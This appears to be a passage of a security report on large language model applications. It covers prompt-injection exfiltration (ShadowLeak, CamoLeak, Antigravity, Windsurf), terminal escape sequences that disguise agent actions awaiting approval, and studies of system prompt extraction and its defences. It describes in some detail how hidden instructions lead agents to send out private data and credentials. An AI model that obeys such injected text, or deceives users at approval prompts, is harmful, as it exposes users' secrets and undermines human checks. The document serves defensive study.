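Links are harder to give up because users need them to check sources. Amazon stopped displaying links in its business assistant, Amazon Q, after a similar report, according to *Trust No AI*. Users then have to copy addresses by hand, which discourages checking. An application could instead show the full address and ask before opening it. This helps when the address is short and readable, but many legitimate addresses contain long strings of random-looking characters, and the Copilot flaw of 2024 used invisible ones. It is safer to make links clickable only if they lead to a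 page the application retrieved, and to copy the address from the application's records rather than the model's text.

Controls on how output is displayed do not stop a model from sending data another way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to find sensitive messages and then visit a web address containing them. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so it could leave no trace in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring software. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that attackers used it against the public.

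A content security policy could not have stopped ShadowLeak, because no browser was involved. The agent's web tool needs limits on which addresses it can open after the agent has read private data. The application can also ask the user to approve some actions. For example, Copilot in Outlook drafts an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Microsoft acknowledges that such steps make a product less convenient.

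### Terminals and code editors

A terminal receives text and commands in a single stream. The escape character (ASCII 27) begins an *escape sequence*, which the terminal carries out as a command instead of displaying. Programs use these sequences to colour text, move the cursor and clear the screen. A coding agent that runs in a terminal prints the model's replies, the contents of files and the results of commands. If the harness prints them unchanged, anyone who can influence that text can also control the display. OWASP's 2026 extension of improper output handling covers terminals for this reason.

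The main danger is that escape sequences can deceive the user. A sequence can move the cursor back and overwrite a line, hiding a warning or making a different command appear to be awaiting approval. The user may then approve something other than what the agent will run, which undermines the approval prompts that protect against destructive tool calls. Many terminals also support links whose visible text differs from the address behind them, and some let a sequence place text on the clipboard, which the user might later paste as a command. The effects vary between terminal programs, so a tool that is safe in one may be unsafe in another.

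If an application writes model output to a log file, any escape sequences in the output have no effect until an administrator displays the log in a terminal. This is the terminal counterpart of stored XSS, and the administrator may have far more access than the user whose conversation produced the text.

The remedy resembles output encoding. Before printing untrusted text, the harness removes control characters or replaces them with visible symbols, keeping only those it needs, such as line breaks and tabs. The filter should cover all control characters, not just the escape character, because some terminals accept others as the start of a sequence. The harness can then add its own colours. Filtering removes the red and green from test results and turns progress bars into a series of lines. A developer can restore the colours by allowing only colour sequences, but text in the same colour as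 the background would then be invisible.

Code editors have the same problem as chat windows because many show replies as formatted Markdown. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, Willison describes a data leak through images in the VS Code version of Copilot. GitHub fixed it in 2024 by refusing images from untrusted domains. Willison had already seen the same flaw in ChatGPT, Google Bard and several other products. Copilot Chat on GitHub's website was still vulnerable to CamoLeak a year later.

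An editor also tends to hold more valuable secrets than a chat website. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. Hidden instructions in an online programming guide led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's project and send them out. Refusing to load remote images protects such an editor only if its agent has no other way to reach the internet, such as a browser or a shell with network access.

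## System prompt leakage: how often it happens and what defences achieve

A reply with no scripts, remote images or links can still leak a secret, because its text may repeat, translate or summarise the system prompt.

### What counts as a leak

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines system prompt leakage as the unauthorised reconstruction of protected instructions from a model's outputs. The reconstruction may take one message or several, and may be verbatim, near-verbatim or equivalent in meaning. If the online shop's system prompt contains the line "Refund lost orders up to £50 without involving staff", a reply that copies the line is a verbatim leak, and one that changes a few words is near-verbatim. A reply explaining in French that refunds above £50 go to an employee leaks the equivalent meaning.

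Software can find a verbatim leak by searching for the prompt's text, but a leak that conveys the prompt's meaning in different words is hard to score. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, gave 84 out of 100 to a version that tells the agent to refuse all of this, but only 27 to a correct paraphrase in a different format. The score alone therefore doesn't prove whether an attacker recovered the instruction.

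A model can also leak its training data, such as a phone number from a web page. That information is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and removing it may require retraining the model. The system prompt is in the context, so a developer can change it in minutes. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places prompt leakage at the deployment stage, separate from the risks of data collection and training.

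Yang and colleagues also distinguish leaking from *prompt stealing*, in which an attacker infers the instructions from ordinary replies. A customer could discover the shop's £50 limit by requesting refunds of different sizes, even if the prompt's text stayed hidden.

### Early demonstrations

In 2022, Perez and Ribeiro described prompt leaking as a goal of prompt injection. The best-known case came in 2023, when an injected prompt made Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its full system prompt. According to *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the text included the chatbot's hidden codename, "Sydney", and the rules for its behaviour. Snapchat's My AI also leaked its prompt in 2023.

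Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito systematically tested how well attackers can recover a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. In 2024, Hui and colleagues automated the search for queries that extract prompts with PLeak, which develops the queries on substitute models and then uses them on the real target. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) report in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that public collections now hold the extracted prompts of Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products.

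### The survey of 1,200 applications

In a June 2026 study, Yang and colleagues tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms where people build and share assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications that varied in popularity, function and category. They sent each one a set of extraction queries from public security collections, repeating every query ten times.

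| Platform (anonymised) | Applications that leaked, of 200 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 178 | 89.0% |
| B | 181 | 90.5% |
| C | 186 | 93.0% |
| D | 162 | 81.0% |
| E | 170 | 85.0% |
| F | 187 | 93.5% |

Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) leaked. The gap between platforms D and F is too large to be chance, but it is hard to learn anything from it because the platforms are anonymous. Ogundoyin and colleagues had found a similar rate in 2025, when 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable. Both studies cover assistants that people build on someone else's platform, often from little more than a system prompt. The rate may be quite different for a product with its own harness and security staff.

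About 52% of the applications that leaked their prompts, or some 550, had included instructions against disclosure. Such instructions therefore often fail, but how much they help is unknown because the researchers could read only the leaked prompts. If 90% of the 136 applications that did not leak had similar instructions, the leak rate would be about 82% with them and 97% without. If 52% did, the leak rate would be the same with or without them.

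Every leaked prompt revealed how the application was meant to work. Some also contained details of workflows (5.1%), documents from a knowledge base (4.7%), the developer's personal details (2.9%) or internal safety rules (0.8%). Access secrets, such as keys for paid services, appeared in 1.6%. These are shares of the leaking applications and not of all 1,200, so the number with access secrets is

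0.016 × 1,064 ≈ 17,

or about 1.4% of everything tested. The category also includes private service addresses and system identifiers, so fewer than 17 may have exposed a working key. Whether the other leaks did any harm is a separate question.

### Whether the models could have invented the prompts

The developers do not publish these prompts, so Yang and colleagues had to confirm each leak, which they did in one of two ways. If a developer had left contact details, they asked whether the text was genuine. The second method required the suspected prompt to appear, with the same meaning, in at least seven of ten replies to the same query. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and both had to agree. Yang and colleagues notified 368 developers, so most of the 1,064 cases probably rest on the second method.

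Repetition alone doesn't prove that an extracted system prompt is genuine, because models also repeat made-up text, as Spracklen and colleagues found with package names. An assistant called Recipe Helper could easily list suggesting recipes and being friendly as its instructions every time a user asks, whatever its prompt contains.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested whether consistency in a model's answers about its system prompt is a good sign of accuracy. In January 2026 they questioned 41 commercial models and accepted an answer if repeated and differently framed attempts agreed closely. The prompt they extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 (1 is identical) to the one xAI has published. In conversations with models whose prompts they knew, consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94.

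In the same study, 11 of the 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong company as their developer, and six never named the right one. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to training on text written by other companies' models. A model can therefore give a stable answer about itself that doesn't come from its context. Only 2% of the extracted prompts were verbatim, while 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general commitments to being helpful and honest. The researchers reached the models through an API, where there may be no hidden prompt. They count all 41 as successes, but the vaguest answers are hard to accept as such.

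Long, specific texts are much harder to dismiss as inventions. If a model repeats each of 20 invented details with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it repeats all 20 only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. A model is therefore unlikely to invent the same detailed rules in seven of ten replies. One developer also revoked a leaked key, which confirms that the key was real. The doubtful cases in Yang and colleagues' survey are applications with short, generic prompts, and some of the 1,064 may be inventions.

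The seven-in-ten rule also makes the count too low in one respect, because it excludes queries that work only once in ten attempts, even though a single success gives an attacker the prompt.

### Tests on current models

Researchers can tell a real leak from an invented one by planting a secret in the system prompt. Serpa and colleagues planted a random 16-character code and ordered the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the code from 363 models available through the service OpenRouter on 6 October 2026. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code, which no model could guess, appeared in a reply.

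The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 81.5%. Another 17 were unreachable or did not produce text, so the rate among the remaining 346 was 85.5%. Fifty models did not reveal the code, including the most capable ones from several companies.

| Developer | Examples of models that revealed the code | Examples of models that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
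| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6, Grok 4.7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | none |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | none |

The models that never leaked the secret were tested heavily, and about 2,700 conversations towards the end of the project produced only one more leak. This is good evidence that the newest closed models protect a short secret better than their predecessors did. Progress has not been steady, though. GPT-5 never leaked the secret, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did. A version of Llama 3.1 also never leaked it, even though that model dates from 2024.

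A model that kept the code secret might still reveal what its prompt says. The test did not count partial or encoded leaks, and Xiaomi's MiMo v2.6 Pro is among the 50 even though it revealed part of the code. A model may also withhold a string that its prompt marks as secret but freely describe its other instructions. Serpa and colleagues add that a real password might trigger safeguards that a meaningless code does not. They stopped testing each model once it revealed the code, so the study gives no success rate per attempt.

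The wording of a system prompt also matters. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) describes 80 system prompts containing sensitive details, written for another benchmark. Only 46 consistently resisted plain requests for disclosure on every model tested. An attacker might have needed no special technique to extract details from the other 34.

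Li and colleagues tried an established attack on 150 prompts, ranging from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and recovered less as the prompts became longer and more complex. They also recovered less when the application showed only the model's final answer, without its intermediate text. They then designed an attack for complex agents that recovered more than earlier attacks, so these obstacles are not a dependable defence.

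### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked inside three small open-weight models to find out why instructions against disclosure fail. When a model writes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*, which determines how strongly that token influences the new one. The researchers compared the attention on the developer's defensive instruction with the attention on the attacker's message:

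DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv).

DAR stands for defence attention ratio. A_def is the average attention on the tokens of the defensive instruction, and A_adv is the average on the tokens of the attack message. A ratio of 0.5 means the two are equal. The researchers tested every combination of ten system prompts, 200 attack messages and 100 defensive instructions, or 200,000 tests per model. The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks than in failed ones, even at the first token of the reply. They call this shift towards the attacker's message *attention drift*.

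Their explanation is that the model first scores how relevant each earlier token is to what it is about to write. The attacker's message is the request it is answering, so its tokens score slightly higher. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights, using exponentials that enlarge the differences. For an attacker's message *A* and a defensive instruction *D*, the ratio of total attention is roughly

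(n_A × ρ_A) / (n_D × ρ_D) × exp(μ_A − μ_D),

where *n* is the number of tokens, ρ is the share of them with a score of zero or more, and μ is the average of those scores.

In the averages that Yang and colleagues report for successful attacks, the message has only a modest advantage over the instruction. For Llama 2, the message has a share of 1.54% and an average score of 0.335, compared with 1.39% and 0.242 for the instruction. If both texts are equally long, the message receives about 1.2 times as much attention as the instruction in Llama 2 and about 1.6 times as much in Mistral. Yet in the paper's example of a successful attack, the instruction receives almost no attention. A few tokens with very high scores may explain the difference, because the formula uses only averages.

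The comparison between successful and failed attacks shows a correlation. Low attention to the instruction could cause the leak, but a model could also focus on the request because it is already going to comply. Yang and colleagues call attention drift a root cause of leakage in some places and a correlate in others, and "correlate" fits this evidence better. Neelappa and Muke (2026) report early evidence, from a hackathon project, that attention to injected instructions affects whether models obey them.

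### Added instructions

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues measured its effect on four models that were leading at the start of 2026. They wrote the system prompts themselves and scored how similar the extracted text was to the original. The "detailed warning" in the table describes the known types of attack and how to respond to them.

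| Model | No defence | Simple instruction | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The simple instruction achieved very little, lowering the average similarity by 6.0%, while the detailed warning lowered it by 18.4%. It is hard to say how much an attacker still learned at a similarity of 0.587, because two unrelated system prompts would also have some similarity.

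Placing protective instructions both before and after the user's message, known as the *sandwich defence*, does not reliably prevent leakage. Nayan and colleagues tested it on four small models against PLeak and against LeakAgent, which trains a model to write extraction queries. On Qwen2.5, PLeak and LeakAgent still recovered the exact prompt in 90% and 93% of cases, compared with 95% without a defence. The defence helped much more on GPT-2, cutting exact matches from 73% to 28% for PLeak and from 89% to 22% for LeakAgent.

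### What the stronger defences cost

A defence that makes an assistant refuse everything would stop leaks but make the assistant useless. Yang and colleagues built LeakBench to measure both leakage and usefulness. It contains 50 system prompts, with 200 attack messages for each of three small models and about 100 ordinary questions for each prompt. GPT-4.1 scored the results from 1 to 10. The table shows the scores for Llama 3.1 8B, the newest of the three models.

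| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness of answers | Agreement with undefended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 | 7.32 |
| Decoy prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 | 6.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 | 5.82 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 | 5.58 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 | 6.87 |

The decoy is a false instruction meant for the attacker to find. Like the plain added instruction, it keeps the assistant useful but prevents little leakage. Agreement with the undefended answers was 7.32 even with only an added instruction, so a realistic target for that column is well below 10.

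An *output filter* checks the reply after the model has written it. The simplest kind blocks text that overlaps with the system prompt. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, such a filter reduced exact recovery of the prompt from 73–95% to 0–19%. It was less effective against leaks of the prompt's substance, and the average similarity in meaning was still 0.33–0.63. A filter that checks for the shop's refund rule in English will miss the same rule in French.

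PromptKeeper uses a statistical test instead. It measures the average probability the model assigns to the words of a reply and compares it with typical values for harmless replies. If the difference is large, it discards the reply and generates another with a dummy system prompt. This works best when harmless replies are alike. The LeakBench applications answer open-ended questions, so their harmless replies vary a lot, and PromptKeeper rejects many of them by mistake.

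The evidence on PromptKeeper's protection is mixed. In LeakBench, its leakage score was about 2.5 on Llama 2 and Mistral but 5.85 on Llama 3.1. Nayan and colleagues found that attacks almost never recovered the exact system prompt on any of their four models. The two studies used different models, attacks and measures, so a developer would have to test PromptKeeper on their own application.

PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the readable prompt from the context. PromptObfuscation replaces it with a *soft prompt*, a set of vectors that have the same effect on the model but don't correspond to readable text. SysVec instead adds vectors to the model's middle layers. Leakage scores are very low because the context no longer contains the prompt's text for an attacker to extract. But the vectors are trained to reproduce the prompt's effects from a limited number of example answers, so they can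 lose a rule that rarely applies. In the shop example, the model might stay polite but no longer apply the £50 limit.

A test with three agents supports this explanation. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent that mainly played a character. It clearly impaired an agent with many complex rules and was unreliable for one that had to look things up in a knowledge base.

### How AREA works

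AREA (Attention Re-Anchoring), Yang and colleagues' own defence, keeps the readable system prompt and the defensive instruction. It adds a soft prompt of eight vectors after them, just before the user's message. Training adjusts these vectors to make the following sum as small as possible, while the model itself stays unchanged:

L = λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u.

L_t is small when the first token of the reply attends more to the defensive instruction than to the user's message. L_b is small when the model answers extraction attempts with a fixed refusal. L_u is small when the model answers ordinary questions as it would without the defence. The λ values weight the three goals. Training used 200 ordinary questions and 20 attack messages.

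To compare defences with a single number, Yang and colleagues convert protection and usability to scales from 0 to 1 and combine them:

TF1 = 2 × protection × usability / (protection + usability).

On Llama 3.1, AREA's protection is 0.91 and its usability is 0.67, for a TF1 of 0.77. SysVec protects slightly better, at 0.92, but its usability is only 0.44, so its TF1 is 0.60. An added instruction scores 0.49. This ranking depends on weighting protection and usability equally. A developer who cares only about secrecy might still choose SysVec, but should probably keep the secret out of the prompt instead.

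AREA also provides a partial test of the attention theory. Leaving out L_t increased leakage, which is some evidence that attention affects the outcome. But leaving out L_b, which trains the refusal directly, increased it slightly more. The vectors can also affect more than the model's attention, so the experiment does not show that attention drift is the main cause.

Defences often fail once attackers know how they work, so Yang and colleagues tested AREA against several attacks designed to defeat it. Leakage from attack messages was between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 without a defence. A stronger attack that used the model's internal calculations reached 2.39, compared with 8.02 without a defence.

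AREA did worse in a test where an AI system wrote hundreds of attack messages and the researchers selected the best ones by comparing the replies with the real prompt, which an outsider could not do. The similarity in meaning between the replies and the prompt rose to about 0.67, almost the same as with a plain added instruction in the main test (0.68). The replies mostly paraphrased the prompt, so AREA was better at preventing exact copying than at keeping the prompt's content secret. Giving L_u less weight restored some of the protection.

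AREA needs access to the model's internal vectors, as does Healy and colleagues' detector of hallucinated calls. AREA must also be trained separately for each system prompt, which took about nine minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The two methods that replace the prompt took 12 to 39 minutes, depending on the method and the model. The results held for open-weight models of up to 72 billion parameters, but Yang and colleagues did not test any current leading closed models.

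### Detecting extraction attempts

Another defence is to detect the attack before it reaches the model, but a general prompt-injection detector may not be enough. When Yang and colleagues tested one, DataSentinel, on the LeakBench attacks, it detected only 38.3% of them. Many extraction requests resemble ordinary questions and don't openly tell the model to abandon its task.

Nayan and colleagues published a dedicated detector, AdvGuard, in October 2026. It sees only the user's messages and checks them in three stages:

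1. A small language model estimates how likely each message is to be an extraction attempt, and AdvGuard blocks it if the score exceeds 0.8.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if they are similar enough. It adds up the similarities in each group of linked messages and looks for unusually high totals.
3. A neural network examines the pattern of links in a suspicious group and decides whether it looks like an attack or like normal follow-up questions. If it looks like an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

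The table compares AdvGuard with two existing detectors. A false positive is a harmless message that the detector blocks. The false-positive rates are ranges across five collections of harmless messages, from tests with four types of attack. The last column covers only LeakAgent.

| Detector | False-positive rate | LeakAgent messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 3.4% to 12.5% | about 35% |
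| LLM Guard | 0.7% to 7.0% | about 72% |
| AdvGuard | 0% to 3.4% | 94% to 99.5% |

AdvGuard had the advantage of being trained for this task, while the other two ran with their standard settings. However, it also caught almost all messages from attack types left out of its training. In longer conversations, it caught every attack message, with a false-positive rate of 1.3% to 3.4%. With AdvGuard in place, PLeak and LeakAgent recovered the exact prompt in at most 1% of cases. AdvGuard added an average delay of 33 milliseconds per message.

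A false-positive rate of 3.4% can still be a problem when attacks are rare. One in ten messages in the main tests was an attack, far more than most applications would see. If the shop's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are extraction attempts, AdvGuard would block about 340 harmless messages to catch at most ten attacks, and some customers could lose the rest of their session. That may be too much disruption to justify protecting a refund policy.

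AdvGuard analyses linked messages only once a group has at least 30 of them, and relies on its first stage until then. This is a serious limitation, because at least 272 of Serpa and colleagues' 300 successful attacks (including those on four models released after their main test) needed just one message. In one set of Nayan and colleagues' tests, the first stage alone caught only 69% of attacks. In another, it caught at least 95%, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% or less. An attacker can also start a new session or use several accounts, and AdvGuard would not link the messages.

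Nayan and colleagues tested it only on small, older models and with messages in English. In Serpa and colleagues' tests, 170 of the 300 successful attempts involved a language other than English.

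## Does a leaked system prompt matter?

Blocking hundreds of harmless messages to catch ten extraction attempts is worthwhile only if a leak would do real damage. People who disagree about the damage are often answering different questions. The security question is whether reading the prompt lets an attacker do more. The commercial question is whether the developer loses something a competitor would pay for. The accountability question is whether the public should be able to read the instructions behind a chatbot that millions of people use.

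### OWASP's argument

OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, the entry on this subject in its 2025 list of risks, deals mainly with security. It states that the system prompt "should not be considered a secret", and its argument has three steps:

1. A developer cannot reliably keep the prompt hidden.
2. Anything that would be harmful if disclosed should therefore be kept somewhere else.
3. If a leak does cause harm, the vulnerability is the secret in the prompt, or the control that the application lacked, and not the disclosure.

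The first step has good support. Most of the applications and models that researchers tested revealed their instructions, and OWASP notes that attackers can work out many of the rules just by using the application. The best evidence against this is Serpa and colleagues' finding that 50 models, including the most capable closed ones, did not reveal a random code. However, a model can still disclose a secret in the course of refusing to reveal it.

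*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested this on eight proprietary models that had short secret numbers in their context. The researchers used only the models' replies to ordinary requests to reconstruct the numbers, and recovered two-digit numbers almost perfectly and four-digit numbers exactly in 82% of cases. More capable models leaked more, which the researchers attribute to stronger instruction following making a model more sensitive to whatever is in its context.

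Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, show how such an attack can work on an open-weight model. A secret in the context slightly changes the probabilities of the words the model writes, even in a reply about something else. An attacker with a copy of the model can collect replies y₁, y₂, … to requests x₁, x₂, … and score each possible secret *s*:

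score(s) = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, s).

Here P is the probability that the model would write that reply if the secret were *s*. The secret with the highest score is the best guess. With about 20 strictly filtered replies per secret, the method correctly identified 24 of 50 PINs, each from 10,000 possibilities. Detection also stayed well above chance when the prompt warned the model about leakage audits.

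These secrets are very short. Scoring 10,000 PINs is easy, but a key of 16 random letters and digits has at least 36¹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁴, possible values, far too many to score one by one. Even so, the results suggest that secrets in a prompt may not be safe even if the model always refuses to disclose the prompt.

The second step is design advice that developers can easily follow for most sensitive content. The harness can store the key for a paid service and add it after the model writes the tool call. The login system can store users' roles. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting the tasks among several agents with different permissions.

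Instructions that shape the model's answers are harder to move out of the prompt, because the model needs them as input. OWASP advises developers to avoid controlling behaviour through the prompt where possible, for example by blocking harmful content with an external system. But an external filter can't replace instructions on how a medical assistant should weigh two conflicting trials. If those instructions are valuable, the developer has to accept some risk that they will leak.

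### The bank's $5,000 limit

One of OWASP's examples is a bank chatbot whose system prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. OWASP claims that this information lets attackers exceed the limit. That claim is hard to reconcile with OWASP's own argument, because knowing the limit doesn't by itself let an attacker bypass it.

Suppose the bank's payment system adds up each user's transactions and rejects any that would take the day's total above $5,000. An attacker who has read the prompt can transfer no more than one who hasn't. The bank probably tells its customers the limit anyway.

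Now suppose the payment system has no limit and only the chatbot applies one. The leaked prompt then helps an attacker a lot, because it shows that the model is enforcing the rule and how the developer worded it. If the attacker talks the model out of the rule, the payment system will process a transfer of any size, even $50,000.

Hiding the prompt would not make this second bank safe. An attacker could find the limit by asking for different sums and halving the range each time. If the limit is between zero and $100,000, about ten requests would locate it to within $100, since ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. The attacker could also try to override the model's instructions without knowing the limit.

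Some thresholds are worth hiding even when software enforces them perfectly. The bank's limit caps the loss from any one account, whereas the online shop's £50 threshold only decides which refunds a member of staff checks, so a dishonest customer who knows it can stay below it. OWASP's advice still helps, because the model can't repeat the threshold if it is in the refund function. Staff can also review a random sample of smaller claims in case customers discover the threshold by trial and error.

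### What a leak tells an attacker

The main security argument for hiding system prompts is that a leaked prompt helps attackers plan. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, calls this reconnaissance. An attacker first finds out which tools an assistant has, which user roles exist and what it refuses to do, then designs an attack for that application. The research group Meiri leads at the security company Akamai studied more than 170 real assistants. An assistant might resist a direct request for sensitive information but still describe its tools and limits. Meiri does not say how many attacks this information made possible, and the same article announces an Akamai product that detects such probing.

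Some of the prompts in Yang and colleagues' survey would clearly have helped an attacker. A few, mostly on one platform, contained the rules that protect the underlying model against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developer of a popular travel-planning application had put a key for the map service Amap in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service at the developer's expense.

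The Amap key is the kind of embedded secret that OWASP blames, but the case also shows a practical weakness in OWASP's position. Many of the developers who replied to Yang and colleagues were surprised that users could extract a prompt. Developers who believe the prompt is private have no reason to keep keys out of it. A platform that makes extraction harder protects those keys until the developers learn that prompts can leak.

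SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* describes a support chatbot whose prompt contains an internal code for premium customers. An attacker who learns the code uses it to pose as a premium customer. The leak helps the attacker only because the application accepts the code as proof of status. If the application checked the customer's account instead, knowing the code wouldn't help.

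A rough formula shows why both sides have a point. Let *q* be the probability that an application has an exploitable flaw. Let f₀ be the probability that an attacker finds the flaw without the prompt, and f₁ the probability with it. Disclosure then adds

q × (f₁ − f₀)

to the probability of a successful attack. OWASP's advice is meant to reduce *q*, and if *q* were zero, disclosure would add nothing. Real applications have flaws, so a leak may well add some risk. The amount depends on how easily the attacker could have found the flaw anyway.

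### Windsurf and EmailGPT

Yang and colleagues cite two public reports as evidence that leaked prompts can lead to more serious attacks, but the reports give this claim only limited support.

The first concerns Windsurf, a code editor with an AI agent. *Hijacking Windsurf*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes how a researcher read the agent's system prompt to look for tools that an injection could call. One tool could open web addresses without the user's approval. Instructions hidden in a source code file then made the agent read a file of secrets on the programmer's computer and send its contents to an outside server in a web request.

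The prompt helped the researcher find the tool quickly, but an attacker could probably have found it by installing Windsurf and asking it to read a web page. The researcher also demonstrated an attack that sent the secrets out through an image address without using the tool. Embrace The Red recommends requiring approval for untrusted servers, keeping a list of trusted domains, and not displaying images or links from other domains. Hiding the prompt is not among the recommendations. The researcher reported both flaws in May 2025 and published them about three months later. Windsurf then promised to work on fixes but gave no date.

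The second report concerns EmailGPT, a service and browser extension that helps people write emails in Gmail (CVE-2024-5184). Yang and colleagues describe an assistant that exposed its system prompt and bypassed its controls. Alshehri (2024), the researcher who found the flaw, states in *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* that an attacker could make the service leak its prompts "and/or execute unwanted prompts". NVD's *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* repeats this wording. The leak was therefore one possible result of the injection, not a necessary step towards the others. Alshehri lists three harms, of which only the first depends on a leak: the loss of intellectual property, denial of service, and the cost of repeated requests to an AI provider that charges for each one.

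The severity scores don't establish how serious the leak was. Alshehri's advisory rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium). That score counts only a loss of confidentiality, although the advisory also lists denial of service. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, shows 9.1 (critical). Under the same scoring system, a loss of confidentiality alone can score at most 8.6, so the higher score must include some other damage.

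In both cases, an attacker could have done most of the damage without reading the prompt, but two cases are too few to show that prompt leaks never matter to security.

### The ratings from Alibaba and Baidu

Yang and colleagues reported system prompt leaks to six platforms. Alibaba and Baidu classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid bounties. The other four platforms acknowledged the reports but assigned no severity.

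The paper does not give the two companies' reasons. A plausible one is that the prompts belong to the platforms' customers. If the online shop's assistant reveals its instructions, the shop mainly exposes its own information. But a platform that hosts other developers' assistants and normally hides their prompts gives those developers reason to expect confidentiality, and their surprise at the leaks suggests that they did expect it.

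Leaking a system prompt does not in itself meet the three-condition test for a vulnerability, because no component acts on the text with borrowed authority. It can still meet the CVE Program's broader definition, so a medium rating is defensible for a platform that has led developers to expect their prompts to stay private. Microsoft refuses to treat its own Copilot prompt as a security boundary, which is consistent with this view because Microsoft wrote that prompt and can decide whether it needs protection.

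### Prompts as trade secrets

A competitor who obtains a prompt could use it to copy the application. Yang and colleagues did not test how good such a copy would be, but they suggest this as future work. An assistant that is little more than a prompt is probably much easier to copy than one that relies on private data and specially built tools.

In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for medical professionals, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, in a federal court in Massachusetts. According to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025), it accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Florida to get access and then making dozens of prompt injection attempts. OpenEvidence alleged in its complaint that a Pathway co-founder wanted the full prompt, including its worked examples. Its claims covered trade secrets,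 computer fraud and breach of contract. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade-secret claim the most interesting.

US federal law protects information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether a prompt can still qualify if the model freely provides it. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret, and that the federal computer fraud law does not apply to public websites.

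The law does not require perfect secrecy, so an instruction against disclosure, backed by terms of use, might count as a reasonable measure even though it sometimes fails. But if most assistants reveal their prompts in response to well-known queries, a court could decide that competitors can readily discover the prompts. The alleged impersonation might matter more than the wording of the questions, because federal law treats misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, as improper.

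No court has decided the point in this dispute. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in the Doximity case (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025).

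In its case against Doximity, OpenEvidence calls its system prompt the "crown jewels" of its model. According to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case in September 2025, and two rivals accused OpenEvidence of a smear campaign that November. The case has produced no known ruling on whether a prompt can be a trade secret.

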